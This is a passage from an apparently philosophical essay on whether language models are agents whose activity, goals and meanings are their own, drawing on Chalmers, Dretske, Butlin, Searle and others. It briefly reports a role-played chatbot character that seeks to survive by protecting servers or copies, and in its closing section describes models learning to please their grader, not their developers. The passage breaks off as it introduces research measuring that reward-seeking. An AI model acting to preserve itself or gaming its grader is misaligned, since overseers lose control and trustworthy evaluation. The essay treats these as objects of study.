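Some of the conflicts are also only apparent. A person and a person holding a stick are two different systems, so they can have different properties without contradiction. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about the thermometer, since the variable with that name stands for something different in each analysis. The conditions about goals and adaptation are harder because the verdict changes even though the system stays the same. Those cases have no answer until one defines "goal" or "adaptive".

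The comparison with velocity is limited, because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for agency. Some frames for agency are also better than others. Abel and colleagues mention that one could describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, but this adds nothing to what physics already predicts about the rock. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet suggest that predictive power could guide it, so in practice it would not be arbitrary. Agency is therefore probably real, but relative to a frame.

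Frame-dependence applies to people as well, so it isn't a special objection to neural networks. Proponents of the biological tradition would reply that a cell makes its own membrane, so at least one boundary exists before any observer draws it. A language model has no equivalent, and people disagree about where it begins and ends.

### What in a language model would be the agent?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or a piece of hardware.

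*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The model, understood as the function its weights define, is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, reports Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though no single machine holds it. The comparison shows that a virtual thing can be real and last over time, but not that it can act, since a shopping cart does nothing until a customer clicks.

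The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this lasting conversational partner is an illusion. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next, and that this is too little for anything to persist across them. Birch is asking whether language models could be conscious, but his argument, if it is right, also casts doubt on the idea of an agent that lasts longer than a single token.

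Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the passes much more richly. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later passes can look up. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 8 sets of numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. Its prediction at token 101 therefore draws on 64,000 links to the 100 earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers.

The size of this flow doesn't settle the dispute, because the text and the weights already determine the stored numbers. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually discards these numbers and recomputes almost identical ones from the transcript. Birch could therefore still say that only the transcript and the weights connect the passes. But the stored numbers affect each prediction while they exist, so the model's earlier processing is among the causes of its later output. This is enough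 for activity in the causal sense to extend over a whole conversation, though it may not be enough for a lasting mind.

When a company switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model, Chalmers counts one continuing conversation partner because the new model takes over the conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin count two. They do so because the new model has different weights and can't use the old model's stored numbers, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and form its own inner states.

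### The character and the system around it

Another candidate is the character that the model voices. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the characters from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that picks tokens and runs the conversation. They hold that the simulator has no agency and no goals, though a character can appear to have both. On their view, a chatbot that threatens a user is playing a character who makes threats, and the chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*".

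They also describe a chatbot playing a character that wants to survive. Depending on how the character understands itself, it might try to protect certain servers, the process serving all current users, a single conversation, or a saved copy of that conversation. Any of these could fit the role, so the character's statements about itself can't settle where the agent's boundary lies.

Shanahan and colleagues discuss models that have only been pretrained, and warn that further training might make the simulator and the character harder to tell apart. More recent evidence suggests that it has. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their activations. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four directions in the activations accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between the characters. In all three models, the main direction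 ran from roles that resemble the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. The assistant therefore seems to be a stable feature of these models rather than a passing role. Beckmann and Butlin consider such lasting characters serious candidates for the individual.

A character also extends across conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users may feel able to recognise Anthropic's chatbot by its behaviour, without knowing what a model, a run or a thread is. But recognising a way of behaving is different from finding an agent, just as people can recognise a novelist's style in two books without thinking that the style wrote them.

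Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, looks for the agent in a larger system that includes a language model. Buckner calls bare language models "agent smoothies" because they blend the words of millions of people with different views. They also lack long-term goals and memories that last between chats. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if the insult is deleted from the text, nothing of the quarrel remains. Buckner suggests treating the model as one component alongside others for memory, perception and planning, with a role like that of inner speech in people. On this view, asking whether a language model is an agent is like asking whether a person's language faculty is one.

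### A short prompt and a long reply

Suppose a model receives a prompt of 100 tokens and writes a reply of 10,000. When it produces the last token, the text before it contains 10,099 tokens. How many of these came from the system itself depends on which candidate one has in mind:

| Boundary | What comes from outside | Share of the text from inside |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | All of the text | 0% |
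| The last forward pass | All of the text | 0% |
| The model running through this conversation | The prompt | 99% |
| One of two characters with equal parts in the reply | The prompt and the other character's lines | About 50% |
| An agent system that wrote the prompt from its own notes | None of the text | 100% |

The argument from prompting is thus most convincing for a single forward pass, since every token the pass uses was there before it began. If the agent system had also read 5,000 tokens of web pages, its own share of the tokens would fall to about two-thirds.

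These percentages measure where the text came from, but not how much each part mattered. If a prompt asks for a history of Rome, changing "Rome" to "Paris" would change almost every sentence of the reply. To measure how much the model's own earlier output matters, researchers could stop the model halfway and replace the 5,000 tokens it has written with the first half of another reply to the same prompt. If the second half then followed the substituted text, the earlier output would be affecting the reply in a way that the prompt alone could not explain. The result would probably vary with the task, since a translation has to follow the original throughout, while a long story can depend more and more on what the model has already made up.

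The result also depends on how far back one traces the causes. Suppose researchers could apply the method of Juel and colleagues to this reply, with a rule that always picks the most probable token. The chain of causes would still contain plenty of the model's own text if they traced it back fifteen tokens from the end, but it would end at the prompt if they traced it back ten thousand, as though the user had caused everything. The weights would not appear in the chain, because the method counts only changing states as causes and treats the connections between nodes as background. Yet the weights helped shape the reply, and whether that counts as the system's own contribution depends on whether weights that came from training can be its own.

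## Does a history of training make the activity someone else's?

A model's weights shape everything it writes, and the model did not choose them. Some sceptics conclude that whatever a network does is really the work of whoever or whatever shaped it. Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments from a model's causal history "etiological". Applied to activity, the argument from origin is:

1. A trained network's dispositions come entirely from its designers, its training data and the optimizer, the program that carries out gradient descent.
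2. If a system's dispositions come entirely from outside it, what it does belongs to whoever or whatever supplied them.
3. So what a trained network does is not its own.

Premise 1 is close enough to the truth. Training also starts from random weights, but those come from outside the network too. Premise 2 is much less obvious, and probably gets some of its appeal from the older, narrower idea that a machine does only what someone has told it to do.

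### Lovelace's objection

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G she warned against exaggerating its powers: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything ..." Her main example was a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers. Twenty-five cards, each ordering one arithmetical operation, could calculate as many of the numbers as anyone wanted. Lovelace might not know a given number in advance, but she had ordered every step of its calculation.

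Turing (1950) gave two replies. In the first, he took the objection to mean that a machine can never take people by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated in a hurry. But he also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, nobody would learn anything by working out the consequences of what they already knew.

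Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone. This is a good objection to Turing's first reply, since a machine may surprise its owner only because the owner is bad at arithmetic.

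Delacroix thinks that originating something means trying to challenge what other people expect while still making sense to them. By that standard, the Go program AlphaGo did not originate anything with its "move 37", which no expert had anticipated. The move was one of a vast number that the rules already allowed, and it was the experts who saw that it undermined their assumptions about strategy. But the axioms of mathematics determine which theorems are provable just as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal, and Delacroix still counts the friend's theorem as original. The difference must therefore be in what the friend was trying to do. Part of the dispute between sceptics and their opponents is whether a network can try to do anything.

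Turing's second reply is better. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to insist that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is a recent example in Turing's favour. Its makers knew how to train it, but they could not have ordered the steps of the disproof, because nobody knew them. Lovelace's description is therefore wrong about this model, though it may have been right about the Analytical Engine.

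This example is consistent with premise 1, since the makers still set up the process that produced the weights. Premise 2 becomes harder to apply. The designers did not know the disproof, no author in the training data had written it down, and the optimizer is only a rule for changing numbers. All of them contributed, but a mathematician's teachers and textbooks also contribute to her proofs without being their authors. A sceptic can answer that the disproof belongs to nobody, just as nobody designed the shape of a snowflake. So besides showing that no one else is the author, we need an account of what would make a disposition the network's own.

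### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske gives one such account in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), which distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A *triggering cause* is the event that sets off an effect. A *structuring cause* is whatever made that event have that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

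Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 °F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody connected it that way, which is a structuring cause. For a chatbot, the prompt is the triggering cause, and training is a structuring cause because it gave the model its way of replying. The argument from prompting was about the triggering cause, whereas the argument from origin is about the structuring cause.

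Dretske used this distinction to explain how thoughts can cause behaviour. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever that state occurs. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, so the correlation is part of the reason the state now causes pecking. Dretske held that this makes the pecking an action, meaning behaviour governed by thought.

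In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske contrasted cases of this kind with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change. But the plant works this way because the change helped its ancestors attract pollinators, not because of anything that happened in its own life. Likewise, a thermostat's inner state controls the heater because of what an engineer knew about metal strips. Dretske's animal example was a bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly and then avoids the viceroy, a harmless butterfly that looks much the same. The bird is wrong about the viceroy, but its own experience explains its behaviour.

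On this view, a history of learning makes a disposition the individual's own, so it can't also make it someone else's. Yet Dretske did not draw this conclusion about machines. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because he thought nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Trained networks are both. Butlin finds the claim surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in networks five years earlier.

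### Is gradient descent the right kind of learning?

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it develops a pattern of activations that occurs when the picture shows a panda. Because this pattern correlates with pandas, gradient descent tends to preserve weights that lead from it to the answer "panda". Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions for agency.

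Butlin takes this as a reason to think the conditions are too weak. AlexNet's function is to classify pictures, but a heart also has a function without being an agent, and AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin proposes that an agent's learning must also be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning how an output now affects what the system can achieve later. AlexNet's training cannot be sensitive to this, because the network's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

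Reinforcement learning can be. In this kind of training, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction of

*R* + γ × *Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

*R* is the reward just received, *Q*(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

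Suppose a program can either take 1 point and end the game, or open a door. Opening the door earns nothing, but behind it is a switch that earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the result of the formula. The first time the program opens the door, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for the door stays at 0. When it presses the switch, the result is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for the switch rises to 5. The second time it opens the door, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for taking the single point cannot exceed 1, so the program now prefers the door, although opening it has never earned anything.

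Butlin counts this as producing an output for the sake of a later result, and holds that systems trained in this way have goals and are agents in a minimal sense. A language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent in this sense, because the next token in its training always comes from the text, whatever the model predicted. Butlin says the same of a network that learns to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. The moves are useful, but this explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining where its training data came from.

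This supports a limited version of the argument from origin. When a pretrained model writes a persuasive continuation of a begging letter, the wish to persuade may belong only to the people who wrote such letters.

The argument is weaker for current reasoning models. When developers reward such a model for working through a problem step by step, its early tokens become input for the later ones, and the reward depends on how the whole sequence turns out. This seems to meet Butlin's two requirements for a language model to be an agent: its outputs must affect its later inputs during training, and there must be some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Pretraining still accounts for much of what such a model does, but Butlin allows that a system can gain agency gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of its behaviour.

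A sceptic can object that the model's reward comes from outside, because a developer's software calculates it, while a bird likes pellets because of how its own body responds to them. But a child who learns to share because a parent praises sharing also receives a signal from someone else, and the bird did not choose its tastes. The sceptic could instead say that the reward has nothing to do with the model's needs, but this is the objection from self-maintenance again, which is about what the model is like rather than how it was trained.

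Another possible gap is that a network's weights usually stay fixed after training. Butlin considers the view that only systems that can still learn are agents, but prefers to ask what explains the output. An elderly pianist who can no longer learn new pieces can still play the ones learned in youth, and past practice still explains that ability. Similarly, training remains the structuring cause of what a frozen network does. Freezing the weights prevents the network from forming new habits, but it doesn't make the existing habits someone else's.

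Ludwig raises a more basic problem for Dretske: a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, return the insult or plan your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. Dretske's account explains how a state came to cause one kind of movement, so it has trouble explaining the other behaviour the same belief can lead to. Gradient descent may offer a partial answer, because how it adjusts each weight depends on the others. In the two-weight network, the slope for *w*₁ was −12 only because *w*₂ was 3. Training can therefore fit an inner state to a role among other states, not just to a single response.

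Ludwig also argues that Dretske's explanation gets the order wrong. On Dretske's account, a state represents pellets only once learning has put it in control of pecking, so what it represents cannot explain how it got control; only its earlier link with pellets can. This objection is a serious problem for Dretske's claim about meaning, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Whether training gives a network's states any meaning is a separate dispute.

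### Swampman and the lucky network

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks off, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has never learned anything, so if agency requires a history of learning, nothing Swampman does at first is an action.

Butlin accepts this verdict. Ludwig finds the same consequence implausible in a similar case. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain that person's behaviour by what they wanted and believed.

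A network could have a double of this kind. Training starts from random weights, which could happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. In the two-weight network, training produced the weights 0.62 and 3.02. If someone drew two weights at random from the 500 values between 0.01 and 5.00, the chance of getting that pair would be one in 250,000. A match across billions of weights is logically possible, though it would never happen in practice.

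The lucky network would compute the same activations and probabilities as the trained one for every prompt. Changing the same inner state in both would change their outputs in the same way. So if the trained network is active in the causal sense, the lucky one is too, and neither is better at starting or stopping anything. A network's history can therefore affect only whether it owns its activity.

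Even there, the lucky network is a problem for both sides. Premise 2 of the argument from origin implies that what the network does belongs to a random number generator, which is hard to believe. Dretske's account could give the trained network goals while denying them to the lucky one, which works in exactly the same way.

The best defence of the historical view is that it can explain what makes an output a mistake. Nobody trained or built the lucky network to label anything, so if it labels a panda as a bear, it is unclear why that is an error. Butlin argues that standards of success come from a history of selection or learning. Many biologists and philosophers explain in a similar way why a heart that stops pumping has failed. This is a reason to treat the two networks differently, but it doesn't help the argument from origin, because it again makes training a source of the network's goals.

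The lucky network also differs from an ordinary copy, because its weights did not come from any training. Companies run their models from copies of a file, often on machines that took no part in the training. Butlin ascribes agency to particular running systems and not to abstract algorithms, so one might ask whether a copy has the right history. It probably does, because its weights still came from training.

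### Manipulated people

Philosophers have also tested the idea behind premise 2 on people. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), concerns a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum acts on his own desires after thinking it over, and he could have responded to good reasons not to do it. The cases differ in how he came to reason as he does:

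1. Neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment and make his reasoning selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly before he was old enough to resist.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything people do.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody else in a deterministic world is.

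Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses a single case. A goddess, Diana, assembles a human zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act she wants thirty years later. Ernie grows up and makes decisions like anyone else. If Diana's plan means that he does not act freely, it is hard to see why anyone in a deterministic world would act freely, since other people's acts also follow from conditions before their birth.

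Michael McKenna distinguished two ways to resist such arguments. A *hard-line* reply accepts that the manipulated person can be free and responsible if their mind now works normally, however odd its origin. A *soft-line* reply looks for a relevant difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary one. Soft-line replies are convincing about Plum's first case, where the scientists keep interfering and may be doing some of the reasoning themselves, but less convincing about Ernie, whom nobody interferes with after conception. The main remaining difference between Ernie and an ordinary person is that someone intended what he would do.

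Each of Plum's cases has a rough counterpart in a network:

| Plum | Network |
|---|---|
| Control from moment to moment | An operator changes the activations during every forward pass |
| Programming at the start of life | An engineer sets the weights by hand to produce a chosen behaviour |
| Strict training in childhood | Developers train a model to refuse certain requests |
| An ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world | Training leads to behaviour that nobody chose |

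The disproof of Erdős's conjecture belongs in the last row. The model's makers may have hoped for new mathematics, but they did not foresee the particular argument, whereas Diana foresaw exactly what Ernie would do. Someone who thinks Ernie's action isn't his own because another person intended it could argue the same about the model's trained refusals, but would have a much weaker case about the disproof. Some of a network's dispositions could therefore be more its own than others.

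Pereboom's and Mele's arguments also concern freedom and moral responsibility, which require more than activity does. Even if Plum is not to blame in the second case, he still planned the killing and carried it out. As with the start button, being responsible for an act is different from doing it, so developers can be responsible for what a network does without doing every step of its work themselves.

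### Evolution and upbringing

Turing compared training a machine to forming a human mind, which he said depended on its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He matched the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, changes to it with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it. Gradient descent is faster for a similar reason, since it calculates each change instead of relying on random mutations.

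Butlin similarly compares learning to natural selection. Natural selection changes which traits are common in a population, and learning changes the dispositions of an individual or the weights of a network. In both, features persist because of their effects. Butlin says the analogy is imperfect, but it is close enough that premise 2, like the argument from prompting, also applies to people. If dispositions from outside make a network's activity someone else's, then a person's activity belongs to their parents, their teachers and the surroundings in which their ancestors evolved. The argument needs another premise to show that a network's activity is someone else's but a person's is their own.

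Developers make networks to serve their own purposes, while evolution has none, but this difference doesn't show that a network's activity belongs to its developers. Farmers have bred and trained sheepdogs for their own purposes for centuries, and the dog is still the one rounding up the sheep. The farmer's purpose explains why the dog exists and who profits from its work, but it doesn't follow that the dog has no goals of its own when it chases a stray.

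The degree of control is a more promising difference. A developer can choose the training data, test the result, go back to an earlier version and try again, which no parent can do with a child. This makes it easier to install a particular behaviour on purpose and gives developers more responsibility than parents have. But developers can control the training without knowing what it will produce, as Turing saw when he described the teacher's ignorance. Diana also had more control over Ernie than any developer has over a model, and many people would still say that Ernie acts.

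A defender could also point out that people can later question and revise what their upbringing taught them. Someone raised to despise a neighbouring people may get to know a few of them, decide that the family was wrong, and remain changed. A model with fixed weights can argue against one of its trained tendencies in a conversation, but without stored notes it starts the next conversation with the same tendencies. This difference is probably the best way to distinguish today's models from adult humans. But babies and most animals cannot question their upbringing either, so the ability to revise it is a better test of self-government than of activity in general. An agent system that rewrote its own standing instructions after finding fault with them would have begun to meet that test.

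The ability to revise one's habits concerns what a system can do now, regardless of how it gained that ability. A defender who relies on it has abandoned the argument from origin, because a trained network that had the ability would qualify and a person who lacked it would not. To make origin itself decisive, the defender would have to hold that deliberate shaping by others is enough to disqualify a system, and accept that this disqualifies Ernie too.

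## Borrowed and original meaning and goals

Sceptics who give up the argument from origin can still deny that a network itself means or wants anything. A bus timetable is about buses only because people write and read it that way. On this view, the meaning of a language model's sentences is likewise borrowed from human writers and readers, and the model's goals from its developers and users.

*Intentionality* is the philosophical term for being about something, and it covers much more than intentions. The belief that it will rain and the sentence "It will rain" are both about the weather. A state has *original* (or intrinsic) intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because others interpret or use it that way.

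Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compared three remarks. "I am thirsty" describes a desire that is about drinking, however anyone interprets it. The French words "J'ai grand soif" mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use them that way. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, since a lawn that needs water has no desire for it. A sceptic can compare a chatbot's sentences to the French words, and its apparent wishes to the lawn's thirst.

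Searle's best-known argument for treating computers like this is the Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rule book for matching Chinese characters by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding Chinese. A computer also handles symbols by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to give the symbols meaning for the computer. Critics answer that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person in it doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, work entirely in his head and still understand nothing. Even if he is right, something else about a system, such as how it came to follow its rules, could give its states original intentionality.

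### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett denied that people have original intentionality either. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If someone inserts a metal slug of the right size and weight, it goes into Q by mistake. Suppose someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa also puts it into Q. Its new owners chose it for that reason, so Q now indicates a quarter-balboa, and going into Q for an American quarter would be a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q is about, and what counts as a mistake, depend on what people use the machine for.

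Dennett also imagined someone hibernating until the twenty-fifth century inside a robot built to protect the sleeper. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for centuries without advice. It may form plans that its builder never thought of, yet anyone who follows Searle must say that all its goals derive from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett then compared people to the robot. If natural selection shaped bodies as machines for preserving genes, as the biologist Richard Dawkins argued, then human goals would be derived too.

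A defender of Searle can reply that natural selection doesn't interpret or use anything. The French words get their meaning from people who already have thoughts, and evolution has no thoughts. If human meaning comes from evolution, it is derived only in the sense that it has a history, so it can still be original in Searle's sense.

This is a good reply, but it makes the case against networks harder to make. If a process that understands nothing can produce states with original meaning, gradient descent's lack of understanding doesn't rule out its doing the same. The sceptic has to point to another difference, such as the purposes of the people who run the training. The coin machine's new owners gave Q a new meaning without changing the mechanism, whereas training changes the network itself, so the example doesn't settle whether the trainers' purposes matter in the same way.

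### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet applies the distinction to language models in an argument about moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, which means taking one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
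4. Transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
5. Transformers are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

In support of premise 1, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, so only the deceiver can be blamed. Promising illustrates premise 2. People who make a promise understand what they have committed to, can later recognise whether they kept the promise, and can admit or disown a failure to keep it. In premise 3, free will means acting for reasons and owning what one does, which doesn't require actions to be random or uncaused.

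These premises are plausible for responsibility, but activity in the ownership sense requires less. A cat can't make or repudiate a promise, yet it hunts for its own purposes. A model could therefore fail Keshet's standard and still have goals of its own. Premise 4 matters more here, because a system whose states have only borrowed meaning may also have only borrowed goals.

Part of Keshet's case for premise 4 is that drawing a token at random isn't choosing it. This is right, since randomness makes the output less predictable without making the model its author. But the draw is only the last step. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent probability to a token that begins a refusal and 5 per cent to one that begins compliance. If the model complies on one occasion, the draw explains why, but the model's inner states explain why it would usually refuse. Keshet's point therefore refutes the view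 that a model is free because its answers vary, but it doesn't show that nothing like weighing alternatives happens before the draw.

Keshet also says that models learn from the correct previous tokens rather than from their own output, and that developers use sampling only after training. That describes pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples whole answers of its own, and the rewards for those answers change its weights.

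To argue that models don't own their outputs, Keshet describes a model that says in one context that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. This is a fair criticism when the statements come from separate conversations with no shared memory. But within a single conversation, the model processes both statements, so its architecture allows one to affect what it writes about the other. Keshet can answer that a model could write a reconciliation without being bound by it, but people can do that too.

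### Does training leave only borrowed meaning?

The more disputed part of premise 4 is that statistical training can produce only derived intentionality. Keshet argues that the training objective encodes regularities in language but not what would make a sentence true. Taken alone, this argument repeats the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective as a full description of what the model learns. Keshet adds an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language. The dictionary defines words only with other words, so the learner never connects them to the things they refer to.

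In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply that the link to cats can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations. Similarly, a barometer can indicate a storm that hasn't reached it, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They add that many current models process images as well as text. Keshet answers that such models still rely too much on text and describe things absent from the picture. This shows that the visual link is unreliable, but not that it is missing.

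People also rely on other speakers for what many of their words refer to. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone can refer to a historical figure while knowing almost nothing true about them, because a chain of speakers leads back to the original naming. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to include language models in such chains. One is "bibliotechnism", Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's view that models are cultural technologies whose output inherits its meaning from the texts they learned from. New names are hard to explain on this view. If a model draws a picture with keyboard characters and invents a name for one part of it, no earlier speaker can have supplied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might then count as having intentions, if attributing intentions to it best explains what it does.

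Even a secure link between a state and the world doesn't explain how the state can be wrong. Suppose a frog has a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and a bee could never fool the frog. Selection-based (teleosemantic) theories solve this by saying that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from a history in which tracking that thing helped the state persist. If the frog's ancestors survived because the state responded to flies, then responding to a bee is a mistake, whether or not anyone is there to interpret it.

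Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network functions much as evolution gives them to organisms, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and gradient descent isn't, since both processes give what they produce a standard of normal and abnormal performance.

Training on next-token prediction can give a model's internal states the function of tracking features of language. After "The keys to the cabinet", tracking whether the subject is plural helps the model predict "are", so a state that indicates "singular" there has failed to perform its function. It is harder to explain how this training could give states the function of tracking facts about the world, because it rewards predicting the text even when the text is false. If a flat-Earth pamphlet stops just before the word "flat", a model that predicts "round" has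 made a mistake by the standard of its training. Millière and Buckner think pretraining looks unsuited to giving states the function of tracking anything beyond language. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic, since representing the world could be a means to predicting text about it. A state that tracked the Earth's shape could have that function because it helped predict most writing on the subject, just as a heart valve has a function because it helps the heart pump.

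Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that post-training can give a model's inner states the function of tracking facts about the world rather than facts about sentences, even if pretraining doesn't. When people rank a model's answers partly by factual accuracy, training favours inner states that contribute to accurate answers. If this is right, a model doesn't need a body or a camera to represent the world, and having either wouldn't be enough without the right history of learning.

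There are several objections to this proposal:

- *Approval isn't accuracy.* People reward answers that seem accurate to them. If they share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it. The inner state may therefore have the function of tracking what raters believe.
- *The standards belong to someone else.* Developers decided that accuracy should count, so one could say that they assigned the function, as the owners did with the coin machine. But the owners changed only how people used the machine. Post-training changes which inner states control the answers, so the developers' standards become part of the causal history of those states.
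- *Functions may not be meanings for the system.* Keshet requires that a thought be meaningful for the subject who has it. When a thermometer shows the wrong temperature, Keshet says, it has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken. A selection-based theory can explain why a network's state is incorrect without showing that the network has any point of view from which it matters.

The objection about approval is the most serious for Mollo and Millière, because someone can accept their theory and still dispute what it implies. Even if the objection is right, a network could still have original intentionality, since a state with the function of tracking raters' beliefs would be about something in the world, though not what the developers hoped. The seriousness of Keshet's requirement depends on what "for the subject" means. If it means conscious experience, the dispute is about consciousness, but if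 it means that the state guides what the system does and the system can correct it, researchers can look for that in a network.

Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that the lucky network's states have meaning has a reason to reject selection-based theories for both people and networks.

### From goals to desires

Goals raise a similar question, since a system can pursue an aim that somebody else gave it. Butlin tests for minimal agency by checking whether learning has made a system sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs. For example, a program might open a door that earns no points in order to reach a switch that does. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin now distinguishes this from having desires, which also requires the system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent, integrated set of goals through learning.

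The door program has a goal but does no reasoning about it. An agent system told to repair a program can reason about its goal, for example by deciding to run the tests before changing the code. But a developer supplied that goal, and it usually disappears when the task ends. Millière and Buckner say this is why most agents built on language models don't qualify as having desires.

This standard concerns how goals fit together and where they came from. It doesn't require goals to serve the system's survival, which would be the biological tradition's test of whether they are the system's own. A machine could therefore have desires on Butlin's account without having any that biologists such as Jaeger would accept.

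The philosopher Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree and compares systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program is highly goal-directed within its game but can't affect anything outside it. Millière and Buckner report that language models show some goal-directedness on this account but score low on autonomy, because they need prompts, and on direct effects, because they have no physical contact with the world. Those low scores fit a language model on its own better than an agent system, which needs fewer prompts and can run code that changes other people's files.

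A profile of this kind describes how much agency a system has, but a high score doesn't show whose goals the system serves. A skilled contractor may plan for months, act on good reasons and change a whole street, all to achieve a client's goals. To find goals that a network hasn't taken from someone else, researchers have to look for cases where it pursues something its developers and users didn't ask for.

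### Models that side with their grader

Such cases can arise in reinforcement learning, where a program called a grader scores a model's answers. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two policies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two policies by changing what models believed about their graders. They used four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

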